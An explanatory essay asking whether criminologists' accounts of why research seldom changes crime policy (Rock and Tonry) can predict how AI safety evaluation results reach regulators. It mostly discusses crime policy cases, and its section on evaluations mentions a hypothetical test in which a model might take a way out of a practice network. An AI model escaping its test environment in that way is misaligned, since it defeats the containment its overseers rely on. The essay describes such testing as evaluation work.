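# Does criminology's gap between research and policy predict how AI safety evidence reaches regulators?

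## What is being compared?

Criminology is the study of who commits crime and why, whom it harms, and what police, courts and prisons do about it. Many criminologists want their findings to change how governments prevent crime and treat offenders, and for decades they have complained that this seldom happens. In 2010 Paul Rock, at the London School of Economics, and Michael Tonry, at the University of Minnesota, each offered an explanation.

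Governments now receive the results of safety tests on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, a much newer kind of research. Rock and Tonry's explanations should help us guess what happens to those results if they describe how governments handle evidence in general. If the explanations apply only to crime, the comparison is just a loose analogy.

### Who makes crime policy

In the United States, the states hold most of the power to set punishments. Congress and the fifty state legislatures write the laws that judges and prosecutors work within. *Prisons and Punishment in America* ranks the state legislatures, taken together, as far more important than Congress because most criminal cases go through state courts under state law.

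In 1984, after more than a decade of debate, Congress decided to put some structure on the discretion of federal trial judges. An expert body, the United States Sentencing Commission, now does this work. It sets sentencing policy for the federal courts, advises Congress and the executive branch, and collects and analyses data on federal crime, according to its *Overview of the United States Sentencing Commission* (2025). Its guidelines bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that the mandatory system violated the right to a jury trial. The guidelines are now advisory, and judges varied from them in about 33% of sentences in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*.

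American policing is even more scattered. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) lists 17,541 state and local agencies. The federal system limits how much Congress can influence their policies, and the Congressional Research Service's *What Role Might the Federal Government Play in Law Enforcement Reform?* (2020) discusses reform within those limits. American police policy therefore consists of thousands of local decisions.

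England and Wales form a single jurisdiction, separate from Scotland and Northern Ireland. Parliament passes the sentencing statutes, and an independent Sentencing Council writes the guidelines that courts use. Since 22 March 2026 the Council has been able to issue a definitive guideline only with the consent of both the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, and the Lord Chancellor, a government minister. Under the *Sentencing Act 2026* either may refuse only on the ground that refusal is necessary to maintain public confidence in the criminal justice system, and whoever refuses must give Parliament the reason in writing.

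The jurisdiction has 43 police forces. John Fox, a senior lecturer in police studies, says responsibility for policing is split three ways. The Home Office, the interior ministry, provides half the police budget and sets national pay and regulations. An elected police and crime commissioner sets certain local priorities, and the chief constable decides how to meet them. Commissioners usually appoint chief constables and can dismiss them, but the Institute for Government explains that chief constables keep operational control of their forces. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones acknowledged that no statute defines the limits of that control.

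The government plans to abolish the commissioners, which will leave Wales needing a new system of police governance (Mansfield, *Could UK policing reforms provide a roadmap to devolved policing in Wales?*, 2026). In November 2026 the Home Secretary announced around 200 new local commands for everyday crime (Home Office, *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime*, 2026).

### The gap, and the 2010 exchange

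A research-policy gap is the distance between research findings and policy. *"Public Criminology" and Evidence-Based Policy* (Tonry, 2010) gives the example of England, which built the world's most extensive system of closed-circuit television cameras although studies had found that the cameras generally did not prevent crime except in very limited circumstances.

A gap like that can exist without anyone having made a mistake, because research can find that a measure works without settling whether a government should use it. German officials rejected community service as an alternative to prison, despite good results abroad, because they regarded it as the involuntary servitude that their constitution prohibits. Even when someone is at fault, the gap alone doesn't show who. Officials may have refused to listen, or the research may have been no use to them.

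Criminologists were making both complaints well before 2010. Chancer and McLaughlin (2007), in *Public Criminologies*, reviewed the argument after attending a London conference on modernising criminal justice. Senior people from government, the judiciary and law enforcement gave the main speeches, and the criminology workshops were marginal. They discussed David Garland and Richard Sparks's diagnosis that academic criminology had gained degree programmes, posts and journals while its influence on policy faltered. Paul Wiles, who had left academic criminology to become a senior Home Office civil servant, blamed the research, which he thought did not give policy makers the knowledge they needed.

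In November 2010 the American Society of Criminology's journal *Criminology & Public Policy* published an article by the sociologists Christopher Uggen and Michelle Inderbitzin, along with five replies. Uggen and Inderbitzin called for a "public criminology", meaning research done in conversation with the communities that crime and punishment affect, and then explained to them in plain language. They adapted the idea from Michael Burawoy's scheme for sociology. In their version, professional criminologists build up evidence for other academics, policy criminologists evaluate programmes for governments and funders, and critical criminologists question how power shapes rules and their enforcement. Public criminologists take their knowledge outside the university and try to change how people picture crime and criminals.

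They thought crime needed this more than most subjects do, because it so easily sets off moral panics, periods of public fear out of all proportion to the danger. Single crimes can produce laws. The abduction and murder of Polly Klaas spurred California to pass its "three strikes" law, which imposes very long sentences on repeat offenders, and the murder of seven-year-old Megan Kanka led to the federal Megan's Law on sex offenders. Criminologists who had good evidence and could put it clearly might, they argued, calm such episodes. Reporters had not often asked them to. By Uggen and Inderbitzin's count, the *New York Times* mentioned professors of criminology or criminal justice 32 times in their best year, 2000, while professors of sociology reached 105 in 1989. (The criminology figure is an underestimate, since many criminologists hold posts in other departments.)

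Their practical proposals were fairly modest. They wanted universities to give credit for public work. They also wanted criminologists to write for blogs and local media as well as journals, and to treat their students as an important audience, since many become police officers, lawyers and probation officers. They admitted that public work could bring hate mail and would not suit everyone.

They mainly wanted to narrow the gap between what the public believes about crime and what the evidence supports. They also hoped for better policy, but conceded, quoting two colleagues, that having convincing evidence and having it influence policy are "two very different matters". A well-informed public could still live under laws that ignore the research. Rock and Tonry wrote about how policy makers treat research. They were less hopeful than the other respondents, though neither opposed the proposal,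 and Rock called his own comments "only weakly critical". Rock argued that the approval of judges, department heads and police chiefs may count for more than that of criminologists. Tonry argued that evidence changes policy on some subjects, in some places and at some times.

### What an AI evaluation is

The AI models discussed here are computer programs that have learned from vast amounts of text and other data. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now.

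An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. It is called pre-deployment testing when the developer or an outsider runs it before the public can use the model.

Suppose testers build a practice computer network that resembles a small company's, cut it off from the internet, and hide a file on the best-protected machine. They give a new model ordinary hacking tools, tell it to fetch the file, and let it work for a fixed time with no human help. It gets the file in six of ten attempts, whereas the previous model never did.

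That result is about capability. With small changes, testers could use the same network for the other kinds of evaluation. To test safeguards, they would pose as criminals and see whether the model refuses to help. To test behaviour, they might leave a way out of the practice network and see whether the model takes it.

The six-out-of-ten result comes from one model with one set of tools on one network where nobody was watching for intruders. A real company might have staff on guard, which would make the attack harder, while better tools or more time might make it easier. An official who receives the number has to judge what it means for actual companies. The official could then warn businesses to update their software, ask the developer to strengthen the safeguards before release, or ask for a harder test. Doing nothing might also be defensible on a result like this one.

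Criminologists also use the word "evaluation", usually for a study of whether a programme worked. If an evaluation finds that a scheme for young offenders failed to reduce reoffending, that finding leads almost directly to the question of whether to keep or close the scheme. The network test identifies a possible danger but provides no evidence about which government measure would reduce it, so even a willing official has more to work out before making a decision.

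### Testing bodies and regulators

A testing body is a government unit that evaluates models but may have no power to issue orders. The UK AI Security Institute is one, and the US Commerce Department has another. A regulator is a public body with legal power to require, forbid or penalise.

Suppose a testing body ran the network test. Its staff could show the result to the developer, brief a minister and perhaps publish. If the developer still released the model unchanged, they might have no power to do more. A regulator with the same result could demand better safeguards and fine the developer for refusing, if its law covered the case. But a regulator may not employ anyone able to run such a test. It may then have to rely on a testing body or on the developer's own risk report, a written case that the risk from its models is acceptable. The people who understand a result best may therefore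 work in a different organisation from the people who can act on it, with a different minister and different laws.

This makes it easy to misread a claim that some finding "reached the government". A university criminologist starts outside government and has to get a finding in. A testing body is already inside, so its findings reach the government in a trivial sense as soon as its staff write them down. Anyone who counted that as success would close the research-policy gap by definition. The part worth following is what happens next, when the result goes to a regulator, a minister or a company executive who can change something. (Developers can act without any order, and a testing body with no legal power may still persuade one.)

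### What it takes to predict one field from another

Criminologists can list findings that officials ignored, but so can people in almost any field that advises governments. A resemblance this common is not enough to support a prediction. Criminology can predict what happens to AI evaluations only if three conditions hold.

The expectation must be specific enough that evidence could refute it. "Officials will sometimes ignore evaluation results" is too vague, because one ignored result confirms it and no number of heeded results could refute it. "Officials will act more readily on results that call for a technical repair than on results that call for holding back a profitable model" is better, because it would be wrong if governments repeatedly delayed releases and neglected repairs. An expectation can also look testable but be true by definition, such as "A policy will not go ahead without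 the people whose consent it needs." That becomes a prediction only if someone names those people before the outcome is known.

The cause of the gap must also be present in both fields. Suppose politicians disregard research on sentencing because voters fear violent crime and turn against anyone who seems lenient. That explanation applies to AI only if the officials who receive evaluation results face similar pressure. If they ignored the results for an unrelated reason, such as not understanding the technical detail, a prediction based on criminology would be correct only by luck.

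Finally, the prediction must be more specific than "politics matters", a claim anyone could make without studying criminology. Tonry saw this problem in his own work. After sorting crime policies by how open they are to evidence, he called his own paragraphs "at best mundane and at worst platitudinous". His account of day fines illustrates the problem. Courts scale these fines to the offender's means as well as the seriousness of the crime, and experience in Scandinavia and Germany showed that they could replace some prison sentences. Germany adopted day fines in the 1970s. Dutch policy makers rejected them on principle. In the United States, the federal government funded pilot projects in the early 1990s, but no pilot site was willing to use the fines in place of prison. England ran successful pilots, authorised day fines nationally in a 1991 Act, and repealed them within a year of their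 taking effect, after hostile press coverage and resistance from practitioners. Politics mattered in all four countries, so a reformer who knew only that could not have worked out which to try first.

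## What does Paul Rock say decides crime policy?

In *Comment on “Public Criminologies”* (Rock, 2010), his reply to Uggen and Inderbitzin, Rock argues that a crime policy depends more on judges, police chiefs and department heads than on criminologists. By then he had spent years studying how officials in Canada and Britain made policy, much of it about victims of crime. He had also been discouraged by two experiences as an adviser.

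### Two discouraging jobs

At the beginning of the century, Rock worked as an expert on victims and witnesses for a European Union programme. He joined missions to ten countries that wanted to enter the Union, and the team reported on whether each country met the Union's minimum standards of criminal justice. The missions' leader told the team at the outset that nothing they wrote would affect which countries got in, because that was a political decision.

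In the second case, Rock helped the Ministry of Justice evaluate a pilot scheme in England and Wales. It let families of murder and manslaughter victims tell the court, after conviction and before sentence, how the death had affected them. According to *Victims and the Sentencing Process*, by Doak, Henham and Mitchell, the scheme ran in five Crown Court centres from April 2006 to April 2008, but the Attorney General announced its successor in October 2007. Rock studied four London trials. His *'Hearing Victims of Crime'* (2010) reports that in three of them the statements seemed to have only a modest effect on the families' satisfaction and very little on the sentences. Rock says nobody read his report, discussed it or asked him about it.

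The ministry did publish an official evaluation of the scheme, but only a year after deciding to extend the main elements nationally, as the news site 4NI reported in *Victim's Families Impact Statement Scheme 'A Success'*. So Rock was right that the government decided first and presented the research afterwards. That doesn't make the decision unreasonable, since ministers may have believed that bereaved families deserved to speak whatever the effect on sentences. Rock's findings might even have helped them, because many people had feared that the statements would put improper pressure on judges.

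### How a policy takes shape

Rock thinks criminologists misjudge their influence because few of them have watched officials make a policy. Some assume that politicians will act sensibly once experts have put the facts in order. Others explain crime policy by huge social forces, such as a crisis of capitalism, and take their evidence from published statistics, speeches and official papers. Officials release those papers after settling their arguments, so the false starts and doubts no longer show. Rock lists ten things that happen before the papers are released.

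Rock first describes policy making as rhetorical, because officials have to persuade one audience after another. Officials can do this more easily by reusing language that those audiences have already accepted, such as phrases from election manifestos or international agreements. An official with a new idea may disguise it as an old one, as Canadian officials did with their Justice for Victims of Crime Initiative. Research is often little help at this stage, because researchers don't write in language that persuades ministers.

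Policy making is also contingent, meaning that it depends on unplanned events. When a scandal breaks or money unexpectedly becomes available, officials attach their proposals to it. It is crescive too, meaning that it grows by accumulation. Once a committee exists, officials find it convenient to give it extra work, and the resulting policy can be an odd mixture of whatever people were thinking about at the time.

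A case from *New Labour policies for victims* (Rock, 2007) illustrates both traits. In 1996 Ralston Edwards represented himself at his rape trial and cross-examined the complainant at length. The Home Secretary and the Shadow Home Secretary both promised more protection for vulnerable witnesses. The definition of vulnerability kept widening while a committee prepared the legislation, and the final measures also covered children and people with learning disabilities.

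Rock calls policy making indeterminate because officials can't know at the start where their work will lead, so they can't tell researchers in advance what they will need to know. It is also emergent, in that facts and motives change their meaning along the way, so evidence that looked irrelevant at the beginning may be useful at the end. The civil service in England and Wales also moves officials from post to post, partly to stop them growing too attached to the groups they deal with. As a result, a researcher may answer exactly the question that officials asked and find, on delivering the report, that they are now asking a different one. This explains part of the gap between research and policy without assuming that officials are hostile to research.

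Rock's sixth point is that officials help create the situation they then have to deal with. They choose which facts, arguments and working methods to combine, and these choices limit what they can do later. His seventh point is that much of this happens through consultation. Officials invite the bodies that a policy may affect to join committees and attend conferences, and may then face demands they never wanted to hear.

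### Whose approval counts

Some of the people officials consult matter far more than others. In his eighth point, Rock singles out those who control strategic parts of the criminal justice system, because they can "block, impede, or accelerate" any plan. A person or body with that power is a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper whose consent a policy needs is also an approver, whether or not they have read the research. Rock thinks a policy will probably fail without at least the "passive acquiescence" of these powerful bodies.

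Organisations whose support the government needs give it for reasons that may have little to do with whether the policy works, such as wanting recognition, resources and freedom to run their own affairs. Most policies therefore contain some concession to them, even if an outsider would find it irrelevant to the policy's purpose. Smaller organisations, particularly private ones, usually have less influence because the government can proceed without them. Rock adds that this is true even when the policy concerns them more than anyone else.

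Rock says it may be "far less important that criminologists endorse a measure" than that "the judiciary, or heads of other government departments, or chiefs of police" do so at the outset, followed later by politicians from both sides of Parliament. He is describing support for the measure itself, not how research findings pass from criminologists to judges to ministers. A judge who has never read any criminology research can obstruct a proposal that has excellent research behind it, or help along one that has none.

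Judges sometimes pass research on. Dunn (2008), in *Evidence-led or cobbled together?*, describes how the Deputy Chief Justice wrote to the judiciary about *In Their Own Words*, a study of young witnesses, urging them to read it and act on the findings. The Home Office also welcomed the study, and a minister announced a review of child evidence. This is compatible with Rock's account, which doesn't attribute criminology's small influence to a shortage of people passing research on. If he is right, recruiting more of them wouldn't help much.

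Rock's history of New Labour's victims policy shows how the need for approval shapes policy. In the early years of Tony Blair's government, no proposal about victims could go to the Cabinet until the Home Office, the Lord Chancellor's department and the Attorney General had all agreed to it. Each could change or block what the others drafted. The Lord Chancellor and senior judges firmly opposed giving victims statutory rights and a formal place in criminal procedure. Parliament eventually passed a compromise, the Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004. It gave victims a code of service that agencies had to follow, a route for complaints to the parliamentary ombudsman, a commissioner and an advisory panel. Instead of formal rights, victims got what Rock calls "elliptical near-rights".

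The deadlock broke in 2005, after a new Lord Chancellor, Lord Falconer, had arrived and as an older generation of senior civil servants was leaving. Activists made up most of the new advisory panel, and half its members had lost someone to homicide. The panel pressed the new ministers for a voice in court, and one result was the trial scheme that Rock helped to evaluate. This is also a good example of consultation producing demands that later constrain the government. Rock mentions no new finding about victims that might explain the change, but several of the people whose approval mattered were new.

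An earlier scheme supports the same conclusion. In 2001 the government introduced written statements in which victims could describe the effects of a crime, even though research had found problems in the pilot projects, as Doak and colleagues note.

The last two points on Rock's list qualify the earlier ones. Officials and politicians often address their public statements to the powerful bodies whose cooperation they need, so a criminologist who takes these statements as a plain account of the government's reasons will misunderstand them. Minor groups also occasionally matter a good deal. In a federal country, a central government that wants to act on local matters may need to show that the public demands action, and may even pay private organisations to demand it.

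### What is left for research

Rock sees only three small roles for research. Officials can cite it to justify a policy, particularly if it supports their views and appears at the right moment. It can serve as a ritual that helps an organisation appear to make decisions rationally. It may also stop some of the worst ideas.

That third role is real influence, but Rock doesn't explain very clearly how it would work. He concedes that a government would be unwise to defy strong advice from criminologists. But officials can quote such advice selectively, and the advice may be ambiguous, late or embarrassing. As an example of politics prevailing, he cites the British government's dismissal of its chief drugs adviser, David Nutt, over his statements about the relative harm of cannabis, alcohol and tobacco.

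Research that begins as a political gesture can still prove useful. Rock says officials in England and Wales justified the first national crime survey as a way of "doing something" after a series of urban riots. In Canada, the justification was the need to measure violence after the country abolished the death penalty. The British survey continued after that political moment had passed, and New Labour later used it to measure victims' satisfaction with the services they received.

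Criminologists in England and Wales once had a larger public role, which Rock dated to the 1960s and 1970s in the notice for a Cambridge seminar, *Problems of a Public Criminology* (2013). In *The public faces of public criminology* (2014), he points out that this earlier public criminology was vigorous and caused problems for politicians, policy makers and scholars. Many of those calling for a public criminology seemed to have forgotten it. He warns that anyone reviving it will have to think harder about how to present it.

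Rock described some of the difficulties in a later lecture at the University of Oxford (2016). Recorded crime was rising steeply, which baffled people, who had expected prosperity and better education to reduce it. Home secretaries had to show that they were fighting it. R. A. Butler, a Conservative who held the post around 1960, faced constant demands from his own party to bring back flogging. Because everybody is his own home secretary, as one official told Rock, criminologists also had to compete with everyone else's opinions.

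The Home Office nevertheless employed about 50 researchers in 1972. The person who led them from then until 1983 recalls in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *From research to policy* that individual studies rarely changed policy directly. They did influence general opinion among policy makers, notably on the effectiveness of sentencing and on situational crime prevention, which means making crimes harder to commit in particular places. By the end of the century, politicians and the media had lost confidence in both official and academic researchers.

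The need for approval can't by itself explain why research later lost influence, because judges, police chiefs and department heads could also obstruct policies in the 1970s. Rock's explanation in 2010 was that fewer officials and politicians were prepared to listen to research. That could change again even if policies still needed approval from the same groups.

### How far to trust the account

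Rock's main advantage is that he studied policymaking up close. *Opening Stages of Criminal Justice Policy Making* (Rock, 1995), an earlier version of the account, drew on linked studies of government departments in Canada and in England and Wales between the late 1960s and the early 1990s. The studies covered policies for victims and prosecution witnesses, the first initiative of a Home Office development unit, and a decision to turn Holloway women's prison into a secure hospital.

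These cases also limit what Rock can claim. The 1995 article is about everyday policy making, in which bureaucratic routines matter more than big outside events. Jennings et al. (2017) examine a sudden shift in British crime policy towards punitive rhetoric in the mid-1990s and connect it with moral panic. Rock's early work was not meant to explain such a shift.

In 2010 he also said that he was describing Commonwealth countries with parliamentary governments. American crime policy is made in too many places for any small group to approve or block it nationwide, and a reform that fails in one state may pass in another. The problem he was explaining may also be partly local. Loader and Sparks warn in *'What are we gonna do now?'* (2008) that the familiar story of criminology growing while its influence shrinks comes from the United States and England and Wales, and shouldn't be assumed to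 hold elsewhere.

Other scholars doubt that close-up histories explain enough. Annison (2018), in *Politics and Penal Change*, places Rock's books on victims in a "historical" group, and notes that critics have dismissed some works of this type as mere "narrative history". He also describes larger-scale alternatives. David Garland traced changes in crime control to changes in the economy, the family and the mass media. Nicola Lacey argued that countries with coordinated economies and proportional representation are less inclined to exclude and stigmatise offenders. We might use theories like these to judge whether a country is likely to become harsher, but Rock's work is more useful for explaining why a particular bill lost half its clauses.

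A more serious worry is that Rock can explain any outcome once he knows it. He can say that the powerful bodies accepted a policy that passed, that one of them objected to a policy that failed, and that a weak group won because minor groups sometimes matter. For example, in his later work *The role of victim advocacy in criminal justice reform* (2023), he found that groups supporting abused women had made the most visible impression on reform in England and Wales. At the time, the press was reporting killings of women and a domestic violence bill was going through Parliament. His eighth point alone would lead a reader to expect these groups to have little influence, but the rest of his list lets the reader say that events had given them the opportunity.

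Anyone testing Rock's account has to list in advance the people whose approval a policy needs, and find out what they want. The law sometimes specifies who they are, as it does for sentencing guidelines in England and Wales. More often the researcher has to judge who belongs on the list, and may be tempted to add someone after seeing who objected.

Rock also says little about where the approvers get their opinions. A police chief may welcome a proposal because of research that became common knowledge in the profession ten years earlier. That research would then have influenced the decision, even if nobody cited it and the chief never read it. Rock half admits this when he defends university research that has no obvious use, partly because it may supply ideas for policy in the long run. In a footnote, he also repeats his colleague Tim Newburn's remark that people who complain that criminology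 lacks influence tend to forget writers such as James Q. Wilson and George Kelling, who had been "spectacularly influential".

### Should criminologists want to decide policy?

Rock advises criminologists to learn how governments work, to expect little, and to be wary of taking sides in political fights. In *What is to be done with public criminology?* (2010), a reply to Uggen and Inderbitzin in the same issue, Ian Loader and Richard Sparks agree that criminologists need to understand politics better, but they are more interested in what a criminologist owes the public in a democracy.

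Loader and Sparks disagree with the many colleagues who want to "cool" the debate about crime, for example by giving decisions to expert institutions protected from public anger. They think this misunderstands the subject, because people who argue about punishment are also arguing about justice, order and freedom, and evidence can't settle those questions for them. They say the criminologist should instead be a "democratic underlabourer". The word "underlabourer" comes from the philosopher John Locke, who saw his job as clearing some of the rubbish out of the way of science. An underlabourer's first duty is to produce reliable knowledge. The later duties are to question what politicians take for granted, suggest alternatives and help create places where citizens can discuss crime properly. Underlabourers also have to accept that their findings won't end the argument.

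Gloria Laycock, a professor of crime science, was not convinced that anyone needed the new role. Loader and Sparks developed it in a book that also describes five existing roles, including the scientific expert, the policy adviser and the "lonely prophet". In her review, *Public Criminology?* (Laycock, 2011), she said she recognised herself very substantially in at least three of them. Her complaint about the categories is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about democracy. Loader and Sparks would see some value in a study that improved public debate without changing any decision, whereas Rock asks whether the study affected policy.

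### What Rock would lead us to expect elsewhere

Rock describes officials who must win the consent of powerful bodies while events keep changing their plans. This is common in government, so little of his reasoning is specific to crime.

If Rock is right, whether the approvers support a measure should predict its fate better than the strength of the evidence does. A measure with strong evidence should stall or be weakened if a powerful body opposes it, and one with weak evidence should pass if all the approvers like it. Opposed measures may be diluted more often than they are refused outright, as when victims' rights became a code of service. An observer would have good reason to reject Rock's account if they listed the approvers beforehand and then saw measures with strong evidence repeatedly pass unchanged over those approvers' objections.

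Dates provide another check. We should often find officials deciding before an evaluation is complete, then citing it afterwards and emphasising the favourable findings. We should also find policy changing soon after a scandal or after new people take important posts, and less often after a study is published. Small outside groups should do best when events have put their cause in the news, or when someone powerful finds their support useful.

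Rock would find it hardest to explain a powerful opponent who dropped an objection after reading a new finding, when the same people were still in office, there had been no scandal and nobody had offered the opponent anything in return.

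## When does Michael Tonry say evidence changes policy?

Michael Tonry is more optimistic than Rock about what research can do. In *"Public criminology" and evidence-based policy* (2010), he says governments around the world have changed policies because of work on crime prevention, and that academics helped transform American policing several times. Some American states also changed their laws on whether people with serious convictions can vote, partly because of research by Christopher Uggen, whose article Tonry was answering.

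Tonry listed only people whose work he knew personally, so the list can't be used to estimate how often research changes policy. But it includes enough large successes to make the usual complaint about research's lack of influence seem exaggerated. He noticed that Uggen and one of his co-authors were the only people on it from university sociology departments, and suggested that the prospects for influencing policy may look bleaker to people who work there.

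He therefore asks when evidence matters, and his answer depends on the subject, the place and the time.

### Moral subjects, technical subjects and the rest

Tonry says evidence seldom changes what officials do on subjects that raise strong moral or ideological feelings. His main example is capital punishment. He says researchers have found no credible evidence that it deters murder effectively, but few officials base their position on that finding. He also counts life sentences without parole and public registers of sex offenders among these subjects.

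On technical subjects, officials often adopt a better method quickly once they have credible evidence for it. Credit card holograms, which made cards harder to forge, spread around the world as fast as the news about them. Countries that already tag offenders electronically buy better tags as soon as they can afford them.

Everything else falls into what Tonry calls "the great middle", where the response varies between countries and over time. One example is community service, which Californian courts developed in the 1960s to avoid imprisoning poor women for minor welfare fraud and separating them from their children. England ran pilot projects in the early 1970s. Evaluators found that about half the offenders given community service would otherwise have gone to prison, and that they reoffended no more than they would have after prison. England then authorised it nationally, and Scotland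 and the Netherlands followed after running their own pilots.

Finland considered community service in the 1980s and rejected it as paternalistic and intrusive. Finnish officials accepted it later, when they wanted to continue a long effort to reduce the prison population. Tonry says the evidence had not changed in the meantime.

### Filters, bounds and windows

Tonry draws on research utilization, the study of when and how research affects policy and practice. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) links the field's origins to federal spending on social science, which led people to ask whether anyone was using the results.

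Before a finding can change anything, officials have to hear about it, believe it, think it important and decide that acting on it is worth the trouble. It then has to get past a series of filters, which Tonry takes from a 2003 chapter he wrote with David Green. He only lists them in 2010, but examples from his work make them easier to understand:

- The prevailing paradigm is what most people in a field take for granted about a problem. In the 1970s, for instance, many people believed that "nothing works" to rehabilitate offenders, which left little room for research on treatment.
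- The prevailing ideology is a shared view of what governments ought to do. German officials long refused to tag offenders because they considered it an unacceptable invasion of privacy, despite evidence that tagging could replace prison.
- Short-term political considerations include elections and bad headlines. Tonry (2003), in *Evidence, Elections and Ideology in the Making of Criminal Justice Policy*, examined criminal justice proposals that Tony Blair's government called evidence-based. He concluded that ministers were largely trying to placate the judges, leave the Conservatives with nothing to attack and limit the political damage from outrageous crimes.
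- Short-term bureaucratic considerations include an agency's budget, its workload and its preference for carrying on as before.

Filters are considerations, while Rock's approvers are people and organisations. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, since a judge may oppose a measure because of ideology, workload or both. The filters also explain why better evidence may not help. If officials reject tagging because they think it violates privacy, another study showing that it reduces imprisonment doesn't address their objection.

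In any given place and time, some policy changes are so far from accepted opinion that they are impossible or even unimaginable. Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor who studied how governments use research, called this boundedness. Two other scholars, Charles Lindblom and David Cohen, explained how these limits might move. They thought systematic research could influence an important decision only after "social learning" had changed people's attitudes enough to overcome what everyone thought they already knew.

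A window of opportunity is a limited period when a policy change that was politically impossible becomes possible. Tonry's example is American gun control. The risks of private gun ownership were well known, but Congress passed its most ambitious gun laws only in the late 1960s, after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. It later weakened major provisions. Boundedness still applies while a window is open, so a complete ban on private guns would probably have had no chance even after the assassinations.

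Tonry's other gun example is weaker. He says the Brady law on gun sales followed the attempted assassination of President Reagan in the early 1980s, but the shooting was in 1981 and Congress didn't pass the law until 1993. If a window can stay open for twelve years, or reopen long after the event, it's hard to say which policy changes the idea of windows doesn't explain.

### Politicians and managers have different problems

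Tonry says the problems are political at the policy level and managerial at the level of practice. Legislators and ministers have several aims and answer to several groups. They may understand a finding and still have reasons to do something else.

Police commanders and prison managers have constituencies too, but their problem is more often how to carry out a change. Someone has to tell them about the evidence, find the money and persuade staff to give up a familiar routine. A clear summary and a training budget might solve much of that, but they wouldn't do much to persuade a minister who fears losing an election.

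England's Crime Reduction Programme was intended to improve criminal justice through evidence. The government budgeted £400 million for it over ten years but abandoned it within three. Tonry blames insufficient resources, heavy-handed central planning and poor implementation, as well as political interference.

### Car locks

Tonry mentions laws requiring ignition locks in new cars as an example of a technical measure that governments accepted. He notes that people commonly credit these laws with large falls in car theft in many countries.

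Steering locks spread slowly, and governments introduced them in different ways. Webb (1994) writes in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* that West Germany was the first country to make anti-theft devices compulsory, in 1961. The rules allowed several devices, and manufacturers chose a lock that stops the steering wheel from turning. Manufacturers in Britain and the United States did the same about ten years later. The British Home Office negotiated a voluntary agreement with the industry, while the American government set a safety standard when reports were circulating that joyriders were between 47 and 200 times more likely to crash than other drivers.

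The best evidence came after these decisions. In a British study published by the Home Office in 1976, new cars made up 20.9% of the sampled stolen vehicles in 1969, just before the locks were introduced, and 5.1% in 1973. However, thieves seemed to have moved on to older cars without locks, and the national total rose by 42%. The same researchers reported that German car thefts fell by 63%, but their German figures included motorcycles before the change and excluded them afterwards. Webb's corrected figure, for all motor vehicles, is a fall of 20%. He also found fairly strong evidence that the locks kept German car theft down over the longer term.

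The locks show that governments will readily accept a technical remedy for a crime that everyone wants to stop. It is less clear that the three countries were responding to evidence, because they acted before anyone had properly evaluated the results.

A more recent case poses a different problem for Tonry. Farrell and Brown's *Origins of Crime Drop* (2015) already cited research from five countries that linked better vehicle security, especially electronic immobilisers, to falling car theft. Hyundai and Kia nevertheless sold millions of cars in the United States without standard anti-theft technology. The North Carolina Department of Justice blames this for a tenfold jump in thefts between 2020 and 2023 (*Attorney General Jeff Jackson Reaches $9 Million Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025). In December 2025 the companies settled with 36 state attorneys general and agreed to fit the technology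 in future cars. They will also repair existing cars for free, which could cost more than $500 million, according to Fortune's *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for 500 million* (2025).

Nobody had a moral objection to immobilisers, but carmakers had to pay for them while their customers suffered most of the thefts. Even when a subject is entirely technical, it can take someone with legal power to force a change.

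### Day fines

Scandinavian countries introduced day fines in the 1920s. The fines lasted in Germany but not in the other countries described earlier, partly because officials had different goals for them.

Germany had already decided to use fewer short prison sentences, so its officials needed an alternative. Evidence that day fines could replace prison met that need. Officials at the American pilot sites didn't want an alternative, so they had no use for the same evidence.

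English policy makers in the 1990s authorised the fines before repealing them, so Tonry's claim that they were not receptive to the evidence is too simple. In terms of his filters, the measure got through Parliament before political and bureaucratic considerations led to its repeal. An assessment made when the law passed would have counted it as a success for evidence.

### Boot camps and DARE

Correctional boot camps put young offenders through something like military basic training. By the 1990s American researchers had gathered a large body of evidence that the camps had no long-term effect on reoffending, self-discipline or self-esteem. Tonry says this research had no discernible influence on policy for 20 years.

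Then young people in several states died from abuse by guards, often during strenuous exercise. Politicians quickly lost enthusiasm for the camps. The old research suddenly became influential as officials considered closing or changing them, and few camps survived in their original form.

The deaths made the camps harder to defend politically, though they added no evidence about reoffending. Officials who had to justify the camps could find no support in the research, and those who wanted to close them could use the existing studies to argue for it. If the studies had shown that the camps worked, officials might have kept them and disciplined the guards instead. This is how a window of opportunity is supposed to work, with an event forcing a decision and the accumulated evidence helping to settle it. However, Tonry doesn't rule out that the deaths alone would have been enough to close the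 camps.

He says that much the same happened to DARE (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), in which police officers teach schoolchildren to refuse drugs. It survived 20 years of negative evaluations until federal officials under George W. Bush began to insist on evidence-based education policies. DARE then lost federal support, and programmes closed across the country.

Berman and Fox (2009), in *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice*, give a more complicated history of DARE than Tonry does. The programme began in Los Angeles in 1983, and more than 30 evaluations found negligible long-term effects on teenage drug use. One study followed 1,798 children for six years and found that drug use among suburban pupils was 3 to 5 percentage points higher with DARE. Seattle's police chief dropped the programme in 1996, within the 20 years when Tonry says it was immune to evidence.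 In 1998 a congressional subcommittee asked DARE to revise its lessons, and the federal government left it off a preliminary list of effective or promising programmes. Congress put the list into law in 2002, and many local officials wrongly thought the law forbade schools to use DARE.

DARE also survived better than Tonry suggests. Berman and Fox report that about 75% of American school districts still taught it in 2009. That figure comes from DARE's own website and may be too high, but Rosenbaum (2007), in *Just Say No to D.A.R.E*, still called it the country's most popular school drug programme and argued that it should end or shrink greatly. Tonry's claim that the evidence had a "devastating effect" is much more accurate for boot camps.

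DARE responded to the criticism partly by changing. A foundation committed $14 million to a new version with fewer lectures and more discussion, and in 2007 DARE agreed to use another organisation's lessons for middle schools. A count of programmes opened and closed would not show this kind of influence.

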